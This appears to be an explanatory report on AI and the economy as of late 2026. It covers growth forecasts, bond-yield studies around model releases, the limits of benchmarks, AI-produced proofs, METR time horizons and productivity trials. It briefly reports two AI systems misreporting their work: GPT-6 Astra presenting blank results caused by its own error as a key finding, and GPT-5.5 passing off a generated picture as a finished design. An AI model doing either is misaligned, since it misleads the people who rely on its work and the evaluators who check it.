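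Being close to the technology can also be an advantage. Anthropic has officially predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside forecaster who follows the company closely put the chance of this at about 6%. Anthropic may still be wrong, but since November the AI Futures Project has thought it quite possible that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. People inside the laboratories see unreleased models months before anyone else, so they may have had better information about capabilities.

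The three explanations probably apply to different parts of the gap. The caution about growth before 2030 looks well founded, since AI experts share it and large economies take years to change. Insiders have often been right about capabilities when others expected slower progress, so their timelines are worth taking seriously. The forecasts for the 2040s are harder to judge. The AI experts may forecast 5.3% because of their surroundings, or the economists may forecast 3.5% because they rely too much on historical experience. Both figures are well inside the economists' range of 1% to 7%. LEAP will run for three years, so the institute could ask the same people again about growth in 2050. If their answers rose with each wave, that would suggest they had been adjusting too slowly.

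## How bond markets have reacted to model releases

Bond prices may be a more up-to-date guide to what people expect from AI than surveys of long-run growth forecasts, which appear a few times a year at most. Bond investors revise their views every working day and lose money when they are wrong. Between late 2022 and the end of 2025, long-term US yields tended to fall around the release of leading AI models. Standard theory predicts that yields would have risen if investors had thought better AI would speed up growth.

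### Why yields carry beliefs about growth

A bond's yield is the yearly return an investor earns by buying it at today's price and holding it until it matures. A bond that pays $100 in ten years yields 3% if it costs $74.41 and 4% if it costs $67.56, so yields fall when prices rise. Most US government bonds, called Treasuries, pay a fixed number of dollars, and their yields include compensation for inflation. Payments on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) rise with consumer prices, so their yields are real yields, meaning returns after inflation.

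Real yields rise when people expect faster growth, because people who expect to be richer save less. Someone who expects to be far better off in 2040 has little reason to spend less today in order to have more then. If most people expect this, few want to lend and many want to borrow, so the interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend.

To put this in symbols, let u′(C) be the value to a person of a little extra consumption when she already consumes C. It is lower the richer she is. If she saves one unit today, she gives up u′(C₀). A year later she receives 1 + r units, where r is the real yield. She discounts them for impatience at a rate ρ, and there is a chance δ that some event will have made saving pointless by then. She is just willing to save when

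u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × (1 − δ) × E[u′(C₁)] / (1 + ρ)

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Economists often assume that u′(C) = C^(−γ), where γ is called risk aversion. With γ at 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. If her beliefs about growth follow a bell curve with mean g and variance s², the condition becomes approximately

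r = ρ + γg − ½γ²s² + δ

The yield equals impatience, plus risk aversion times expected growth, plus the yearly chance of an event that makes saving pointless, minus a term for uncertainty. Uncertainty lowers the yield because people save more to guard against bad outcomes. The event could be human extinction or enough abundance that nobody needs savings. Expecting either would raise yields, so a high yield alone would not reveal which one investors expected.

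In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied the relation between expected growth and real yields to AI. With impatience at 1% and risk aversion at 1, growth of 1% a year implies a real yield of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. They also tested the relation on ten-year growth forecasts and real yields from as many as 89 countries. When forecasters raised their growth forecast by one percentage point, real yields rose by 0.2 to 1 points, and by about 0.5 on average. But changes in growth forecasts explained no more than a tenth of the variation in yield changes.

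In the online post that began this work, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low real yields showed investors decisively rejecting the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years, so either such AI was further off or investors were wrong. Low yields are weaker evidence against a small probability of such AI. Suppose risk aversion is 1 and investors see a 10% chance that growth will jump immediately from 2% to 30% and stay there. The ten-year yield would rise by only about one percentage point, although average expected growth would rise by 2.8 points. The yield rises less because bondholders value a bond's payment most in futures where they are not rich, so those futures affect its price most.

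The relation between growth and yields also fails if growth does not make extra consumption less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues accept that yields might not respond if growth mainly brought new goods that people badly wanted, or if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours.

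### Why share prices are a worse guide

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in a day. Björkegren (2026) notes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that the press attributed the fall to R1. Investors may well have concluded that AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. That would be bad for Nvidia, but cheaper AI could easily be good for growth in the rest of the economy.

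A share price reflects one company's future profits, but the gains from AI could go to its users or to unlisted companies instead. Even the overall stock market is a poor guide to expected growth, because faster growth also raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. Suppose that profits grow as fast as the economy, impatience is 1%, risk aversion is 2 and there is no uncertainty. A share that will pay $1 next year is worth $1/(r − g), where r is the interest rate and g is expected growth. If g rises from 1% to 2%, r rises from 3% to 5% and the share price falls from $50 to about $33. With risk aversion below 1, the price would rise.

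Andrews and Farboodi chose government bonds because the promised payments are the same whoever profits from AI. They also looked at Nvidia and the S&P 500 and found no clear movement around model releases.

### Yields around thirty releases

The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. They chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI because these companies' models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For each date, they tracked yields on Treasuries with maturities of 1 to 30 years and TIPS with maturities of 2 to 20 years. They used two windows, one covering 15 trading days on each side of the release and the other covering 30.

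Bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a model release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

Yields move all the time, so Andrews and Farboodi used two placebo tests to estimate how often such a fall would happen by chance. In the first, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set. In the second, they kept the real release dates but shifted the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The second test accounts for laboratories rushing to respond to each other's releases, but it can't use releases after early July 2025, so it is less likely to detect a real effect.

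Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases and yields are unrelated. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. But with 12 bond series, at least one might fall below 0.05 by chance. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also calculated corrected p-values by comparing the largest movement among the bonds with the largest movement in each placebo.

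They then separated the 17 releases around which the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier from the 13 around which it moved later.

| Placebo test and window | 10-year Treasury, all releases, uncorrected | All bonds, all releases, corrected | All bonds, 17 "earlier" releases, corrected | All bonds, 13 "later" releases, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates, 15 days | below 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
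| Random dates, 30 days | 0.04 | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Shifted yields, 15 days | 0.04 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Shifted yields, 30 days | 0.19 | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

Before correction, the 10-year TIPS had p-values of 0.01 and 0.08 with random dates and 0.07 and 0.21 with shifted yields. For all 30 releases together, the evidence is suggestive but not strong. Only one of the four corrected p-values is below 0.05, and adjusting for the choice between two windows doubles it to 0.078.

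The evidence that yields fell is stronger for the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward. Yields fell significantly around them in three of the four corrected tests, and hardly differed from the placebos around the other 13. This doesn't prove that the two groups differ, since the smaller group might have too few releases to reveal a fall. Andrews and Farboodi tested the connection more directly by ranking the releases by change in forecast and by change in yield. In the 15-day window, releases that brought the forecast further forward tended to have larger falls in yields, with a correlation of 0.50 for 10-year Treasuries and 0.61 for 10-year TIPS (corrected p-value 0.003). In the 30-day window, the correlations dropped to 0.15 and 0.22, and the corrected p-value was 0.44. The connection may be harder to see in the longer window because it contains more unrelated news, but a result that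 depends this much on the window needs to be repeated on new releases.

### How large a change in beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi used the yield relation to estimate how much investors' beliefs would have had to change. They assumed that AI begins to affect long-run growth in ten years' time, and used TIPS prices to work out the yields that investors expect on loans starting then. Around an average release, these yields fell by 0.098 percentage points more than they did around other dates. If impatience did not change, then

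γ × (change in expected growth) + (change in δ) = −0.098 points

If expected growth explains the whole fall in yields and risk aversion is 2, investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. If δ explains the whole fall, they lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or complete abundance by 0.098 percentage points. A combination is also possible.

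The equation leaves out uncertainty because Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that it mattered. Yields fell by about the same amount on one-year and ten-year loans. If investors had become less sure of the long-run growth rate, yields should have fallen most on the longest loans, because an error in a growth rate compounds over time.

A change of 0.049 points per release adds up to 1.47 points over 30 releases. Investors who began with the economists' forecast of 2.5% growth would now expect only about 1%, and no survey shows a drop close to that size. With the weaker link between growth and yields that Chow and colleagues estimated, expected growth would have fallen by about 5.5 points, and investors would expect the economy to shrink for decades. If δ explains the fall in yields instead, its yearly value must have dropped by almost 3 points in three years, so investors must have started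 with a very high value.

The repetition is also a problem, because investors who lowered their growth forecasts after every few releases should have noticed the pattern and made the whole change earlier.

Yields have not fallen overall, because other forces have pushed them up. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the large bond fund manager PIMCO, examines the real interest rate that investors expect for a five-year period starting in five years. That rate had risen by about one percentage point since January 2023, but its changes on the 43 days when a leading laboratory released a major model added up to a fall of about one point. PIMCO looked only at the release days, so overlapping windows do not affect its figure. But it does not report how often 43 random days would show such a fall.

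### Why yields might fall on good news

Andrews and Farboodi's September 2025 paper covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. Its abstract attributed the falls in yields to lower expected growth, a lower chance of extreme outcomes, or both. The July 2026 version is more cautious about the explanation and also discusses several ways yields could fall while investors became more optimistic about growth.

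Yields may have fallen because investors expect slower growth. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews calls the fall "very, very surprising", and Farboodi suggests that investors may fear AI will displace workers and hold back consumption. She adds that the researchers have no specific evidence for this. The size of the implied changes counts against this explanation, as do the surveys in which economists expect faster growth if AI progress is rapid. Companies' spending also suggests optimism. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that the five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025 and would risk bankruptcy if their profits did not grow to match. However, the managers who approve data centres may disagree with the investors who buy Treasuries.

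Around the releases, ordinary long-dated Treasuries gained more than TIPS of the same maturity. A lower chance of extinction or abundance cannot fully explain these gains either. Such an event would make both kinds of bond equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices in the same proportion. Investors may therefore also have expected lower long-run inflation.

The yield on safe bonds depends on how fast the people who buy them expect their own consumption to grow, which may differ from growth in the whole economy. Suppose AI raises expected growth for the economy from 2% to 3%, but most of the gains go to shareholders, so bond buyers' expected consumption growth falls from 2% to 1.5%. With risk aversion at 2, the yield falls by one percentage point even though the economy is expected to grow faster.

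The economist Caleb Maresca has built a model in which the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The model shows only that the two can happen together. In Maresca's earlier model (2025), households compete to own wealth before advanced AI arrives, and interest rates rise well before any breakthrough.

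PIMCO emphasises the related possibility that workers who fear for their jobs save more. The finding that uncertainty played little part does not rule this out, because that finding concerns uncertainty about economy-wide growth. A higher risk of losing one's own job could lower yields by about the same amount at every horizon, which is the pattern Andrews and Farboodi found.

**A savings glut.** Rich households save a larger share of any gain than poor ones. The economist Ricardo Caballero argues that an AI boom makes rich households richer, and that their extra savings push interest rates down. Unlike the previous explanation, this one works even if everyone expects to consume more. If AI news made shareholders richer, we might expect share prices to rise around releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no such rise. This is weak evidence against both explanations, because OpenAI and Anthropic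 were private companies throughout the period and much of the gain may have gone to their owners.

Faster growth would bring in more tax and make it easier for the US government to repay its debts. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) gives this as the reason Treasury yields should probably fall on good AI news. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI save the U.S. fiscal situation?* (2026) quotes their estimates that one extra percentage point of productivity growth would raise the fundamental value of the debt by 108%, while one point less would lower it by 87%. An even chance of either would therefore raise its value by about 10%, so bondholders gain from uncertainty about AI as well as from good news.

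Safer government debt can lower yields only if investors see some risk in Treasuries to begin with. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that they do, and that the extra price they will pay for the safety of Treasuries has shrunk. PIMCO estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields came from a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds. Safer government debt would reduce that premium, but so would greater demand for safe assets.

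The price of insurance against a US government default provides a more direct test. If releases made the debt safer, insurance should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of five-year insurance, although five-year yields fell. The gap between corporate and government yields also didn't widen around the releases that brought forecasts forward, as it might have if government debt alone had become safer. These results make it less likely that safer debt explains the fall in yields, but they don't rule it out, because default insurance covers only one of the ways the government can fail its lenders, and AI news also changes the risk of lending to companies.

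None of the four explains why yields fell on good news but failed to rise on bad. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases were not bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by 1.3 points on average around the 17 releases that brought the main forecast forward, and by 0.5 points around the other 13. A release could therefore lead forecasters to expect one kind of AI later and still make them more confident about AI in general.

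### Open and closed models

Nearly all of the 30 releases were closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them. Björkegren added open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. His sample has 47 releases from late 2022 to August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. The open ones include Meta's Llama, models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French company Mistral, and a few from Google and OpenAI.

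By 15 trading days after a closed model release, the 10-year Treasury yield had fallen by 0.195 percentage points relative to its trend (p < 0.01). After an open release, it had risen by 0.128 points (p = 0.07). The statistical evidence for a difference between the two is much stronger than the evidence for a rise after open releases, which is often indistinguishable from zero in other versions of the test. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the average effect was close to zero.

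The pooled result would remove the implausible total of 1.47 points, since falls after closed releases and rises after open ones would roughly cancel out. It would also mean that investors' beliefs about growth may not have changed much around AI releases as a whole.

Björkegren checked whether something other than openness could explain the difference, since open models tend to be weaker and many are Chinese. Yields did not respond consistently to how good a model was or how far it lagged behind the best one, and open models had similar effects whether or not they came from China. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. Andrews and Farboodi, by contrast, got their strongest results by splitting releases this way. In their wider sample, which adds 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell after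 the releases that moved the date earlier, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

An explanation based on who gains from AI fits the contrast between open and closed releases better than one based on growth alone. Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is hard to see why one would speed up growth and the other slow it down. But closed models may concentrate profits in a few companies, while open models let many firms build their own systems and perhaps borrow to do so, which would push yields up. Björkegren suggests differences in firms' investment as one of several possible explanations, and warns that open and closed releases may just have coincided with different outside events.

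Falling yields are almost useless as evidence of whether growth will be fast or slow, because they are about as likely if investors expect fast growth that mostly benefits shareholders as if they expect slow growth. They are better evidence that investors take large economic effects from AI seriously, provided that the releases caused the falls.

### Whether the releases caused the falls

The release dates are so close together that their windows overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days make 1,830 days, but the whole period contains only about 800 trading days, so an average day belongs to more than two windows. Even with the shorter window, it belongs to more than one. Both studies deal with the overlap by assuming that every release in a group has the same pattern of effects and that overlapping effects add up. If GPT-5 mattered more than Grok 4.1, the calculation may assign some of GPT-5's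 effect to other releases. The overlap also leaves few days outside the windows for comparison.

The falls are also hard to interpret because they start before the releases. Some outsiders see models in advance, and rumours spread. Björkegren mentions that a betting market on the release date of GPT-5 began to move only four days beforehand, though hints about the model's quality had been emerging for months. If investors learn gradually over months, a window of three or six weeks on either side of a release will miss much of the effect. But when more of the fall happens before a release, it is more likely that something else caused it.

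Other news certainly affected yields during these windows. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. Andrews and Farboodi made several checks for this kind of coincidence:

- They removed each release in turn, and the results for the 17 "earlier" releases remained similar. Some of the results stopped being significant when they removed certain groups of two or three.
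- They adjusted for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. The falls in long-term yields remained significant.
- They drew placebo dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and employment reports, Treasury auctions and technology conferences instead of from all trading days. Long-term yields still fell by unusually large amounts.
- They analysed 2023, 2024 and 2025 separately, with the one release of 2022 in the first group. Yields fell after the "earlier" releases in all three periods, though with only three such releases in 2024.

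These checks make it unlikely that one bank failure or one set of official announcements produced the result. They can't rule out a more general coincidence, because 30 releases over three years is a small sample and interest rates changed a great deal for other reasons.

Researchers also have some freedom in choosing the dates. Andrews and Farboodi date the release of Grok 1.5 to 15 May 2024, while Björkegren dates it to 28 March. For Google's Gemini 2.0, they use 30 January 2025, while he uses 11 December 2024. Both differences are about seven weeks, which is longer than the 15-day window. Either choice is defensible because companies often announce a model, offer it to a few customers and open it to everyone on different days. Neither study shows signs that its dates were chosen to suit the result, but a list fixed before the releases would be more convincing.

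Neither sample includes the results of autumn 2026. Market reactions to those will be even harder to separate, because OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, its October papers, Anthropic's November models and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came so close together that the 15-day window around each overlaps the next.

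## What a benchmark score or a solved problem shows about useful work

Forecasters and bond investors both have to judge what a new model or proof shows about how much useful work AI can do. In November 2026, the month of the Riemann proof, none of six leading models could do one research organisation's ordinary work to the standard it expects of its staff.

### From a test to a job

In October, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the requirements they would set for a colleague. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these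 results if an employee had handed it in. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard.

Some of the errors could not occur in a mathematics exam, where the examiner designs the questions and marks the answers. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities.

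*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three tests made up of office and freelance tasks. In all three, the AI gets one fixed set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. An employee would ask what the client really wanted, look for files in several places and know which company policies apply.

Even a good answer saves less time than it seems to, because someone has to check it. Suppose a task takes a worker H hours, an AI gets it right with probability p, and checking the AI's answer takes c hours. If she redoes every failed attempt from scratch, the task takes her on average

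c + (1 − p) × H hours

A worker gives an AI a task that would take her four hours, spends an hour checking the result, and does the task herself if the result is wrong. She spends an average of 3 hours per task if the AI is right half the time, and 1.4 hours if it is right 90% of the time. If checking takes two hours, the AI that is right half the time saves her nothing. Going from 90% to 99% saves only about another 22 minutes per task. If she trusts the AI enough to stop checking, she also saves the hour of checking, but about one result in a hundred will be wrong without her knowing.

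Many jobs consist of linked steps. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten in a row only 60% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes all ten 90% of the time. In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI found that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, still failed about one in three attempts on structured tests.

The gap is wider for work with no clear right answer. Laboratories improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check for success, as in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's recent tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people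 at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why high scores stop being informative

Benchmarks lose value as models improve. Stanford HAI reports that the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions designed to be hard for AI, and that tests meant to last for years are now saturated within months. On FrontierMath, for example, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the benchmark's hardest group of problems.

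GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 problems in that group, so a much better model could gain only one more. The score is also a poor measure of reliability, because one failure in 41 is statistically compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about one in eight to one in 1,600. An employer would have to check all of the model's work at the first rate, but perhaps none of it at the second. A benchmark of this size can hardly detect small differences in reliability near the top of the scale, where they matter most for work.

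Tests can also fail to distinguish between models long before any model gets full marks. On the tests of tax, mortgage, finance and legal work in Stanford HAI's report, models score between 60% and 90%, and as little as three points separates the top fifteen. A reported 100% can also mean matching a human baseline rather than getting full marks. Stanford HAI puts 2025 performance on SWE-bench Verified close to 100% by this measure, but the best raw score was 80.9%.

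A system that scores well on one task may do poorly on a seemingly related one. In the same report, robots completed 89.4% of the tasks on a simulated test but only 12% of real household tasks. The best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Newer systems have probably done better on both the household tasks and the clocks.

### What the theorems of 2026 change in practice

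The autumn's proofs show that AI can do very hard mathematics, but most of them have little immediate practical value.

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. Phones and medical scanners compute it constantly, using a method from the 1960s that takes about n log n operations for n data points. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 24 November OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that no method can use substantially fewer. The proof applies to the standard model for such calculations, in which an algorithm only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants.

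For a million data points, log n is about 20 (to base 2) and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method would need about 4.5 times fewer operations if everything else were equal. Formulas of this kind leave out a constant multiplier, which can be large. If the new method's multiplier were ten times the old one's, the new method would be faster only when √(log n) was above 10. That requires more than 2^100, or about 10^30, data points, far more than all the world's computers could store. Programmers have also spent decades adapting the old method to real chips, where moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic. The second half of the theorem may be just as useful to engineers, because it shows that no algorithm of this type can save much more.

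Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest mix of crude oils for a refinery. On the same day, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for it, meaning an efficient one whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. This settles what *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) calls one of the two big open problems in optimization. Most commercial software stores numbers to about 16 digits, so earlier algorithms' dependence on digits rarely matters much to its users.

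Something similar happened in 1979, when Leonid Khachiyan found the first polynomial algorithm for linear programming, but it was much too slow to replace existing software. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar published a different method that was fast in practice, and methods based on it are now standard. The new algorithm may also lead to better software eventually, but someone will have to find a practical version and show that it beats programs that already work well.

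The proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to GDP directly. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and many had proved theorems that assumed it. Those theorems no longer need the assumption, but the lack of a proof had not delayed any product. The proof also does not provide a way to factor large numbers, so it does not break encryption that depends on factoring being hard.

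The result is much better evidence about AI's ability to do research, because Claude helped find an argument that people had failed to find for 167 years. The evidence is strongest for research that starts from a precise question. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes First Proof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not published. OpenAI attempted the problems in February and claimed six correct answers, though one of its prompts suggested a particular technique to the model. The autumn's results have surpassed that score, but they have not answered the First Proof creators' point that most research consists of working out what the question is.

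Gains in mathematics do not carry over evenly to other work. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lee finds in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics on that scale but scored 164 for software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

Mathematicians can also accept a failure rate that few employers would. OpenAI's model solved about one in eleven of the problems behind the October papers. By the formula above, an AI that succeeds one time in eleven saves a worker time only if checking an answer takes less than 9% as long as doing the task. Lean can make checking a proof that fast, but no similar program exists for checking a marketing plan. Cost matters less in mathematics too. Axios reports that OpenAI does not intend to claim the $1 million prize for the Navier–Stokes problem,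 though its attempt cost millions.

Some proofs are much closer to practical use. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first fixed bugs it had found. One set of proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

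Claude's proofs about these libraries are better evidence of useful work than a deeper theorem with no users, because people already use the libraries and can benefit from a fixed bug without inventing anything new. A computer can check the proofs, so people can trust them with little checking of their own. This kind of work has also taken a lot of labour in the past. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years, although that proof covered much more of the program's behaviour, so the projects are not directly comparable. Claude's proofs also cover only the properties that someone specified.

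### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, which the AI Futures Project uses in its forecasts, expresses test scores in a unit that people understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it with a required success rate of 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. It can be written as

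chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the expert's time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A model can have a long horizon and still be unreliable. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The best 80% horizon around then was 1.5 hours. If both figures describe the same model, b is about two thirds, and the curve gives a 99% horizon of 44 seconds. That last figure is too long an extrapolation to take literally, but a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours clearly could not work unsupervised for that long.

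In November, METR updated the measure with tasks that take people much longer (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). GPT-6 Astra's horizon is now about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), who cites The Information. In January, Cotra expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20% chance of one longer than about 40 hours. A model released in September reached roughly 40 hours.

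The trend is more dependable than any single horizon:

- There have been few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objected that people were drawing large conclusions from just 14 tasks. In January METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.
- Equal multiples are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
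- The human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Results from inside the laboratories suggest that horizons are much shorter in everyday work than on benchmarks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. On the curve above, a model with a 40-hour horizon should finish about 85% of three-hour tasks. The agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of one kind of complex programming task. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work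 and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from another index instead of using METR's direct measurements, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but the method alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Tests made from paid work

Other researchers have built tests from work that people are paid to do. The three that Brand and Burnham reviewed differ a great deal.

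| Test | Tasks | Average time for a professional | Who judges the result | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (OpenAI) | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts, who compare it with a professional's work | 74% in February 2026 |
| APEX-Agents (Mercor) | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | An AI, using a list of required facts | 30% in February 2026, 75.5% by the autumn |
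| Remote Labor Index (Center for AI Safety and Scale AI) | 240 freelance projects | 29 hours | People, who compare it with the freelancer's work | 4% in February 2026, 41.3% in November |

On GDPval, experts judged GPT-5.2 Pro's work better than the professional's on 60% of tasks and as good on 14%. The combined score of 74% does not mean that AI could do 74% of the professionals' jobs. The experts who wrote the tasks supplied the necessary information, and about 5% of the tasks require a forecast of events that have already happened. The higher APEX-Agents score comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* and is for a revised version of the test, which may account for part of the rise.

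The Remote Labor Index comes closest to a real transaction. Its 240 projects were real commissions, including product animations, floor plans and music arrangements, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts their total value at more than $140,000. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. It was 2.5% when the test came out. In July 2026 Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for November as 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

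A rise of this size can change whether AI is worth using. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, while clients had paid freelancers about $600 on average. If Fable 5 spent the full amount each time, an acceptable result cost about $950 at its success rate of 15.8%. With the same budget, an acceptable result would cost about $360 at Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3%. So AI may have gone from more expensive than a freelancer to cheaper within four months. This estimate leaves out the time clients would spend finding the acceptable results. It also assumes that Fable 5.2 had the same budget and that AI doesn't succeed mainly on the cheaper projects.

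Telling good results from bad ones is hard. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about the work of older models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge could discover the fakery only by opening the crude 3D model behind the picture.

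Time horizons aren't a useful measure for these projects, because the models did no worse on those that took freelancers longer. Transcribing music can be quick for a professional but too hard for AI, and a model may finish programming work in minutes that would take a person hours. Even a score of 100% would not mean that freelancers had nothing left to do. *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours than others.

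### Trials with people at work

Most people use AI as an assistant, so the most direct evidence about output comes from comparing people's work with and without it. METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

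Later models have made that result out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the original group's time by 18% and the new group's by 4%, although both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

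Leaving a few tasks that AI speeds up greatly out of a trial can hide most of the benefit. Imagine a programmer with nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without it and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the programmer left the tenth task out of the trial, METR would measure no saving.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on workers' impressions, which in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI made people faster or slower. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median worker reported being three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The difference makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the 2025 trial.

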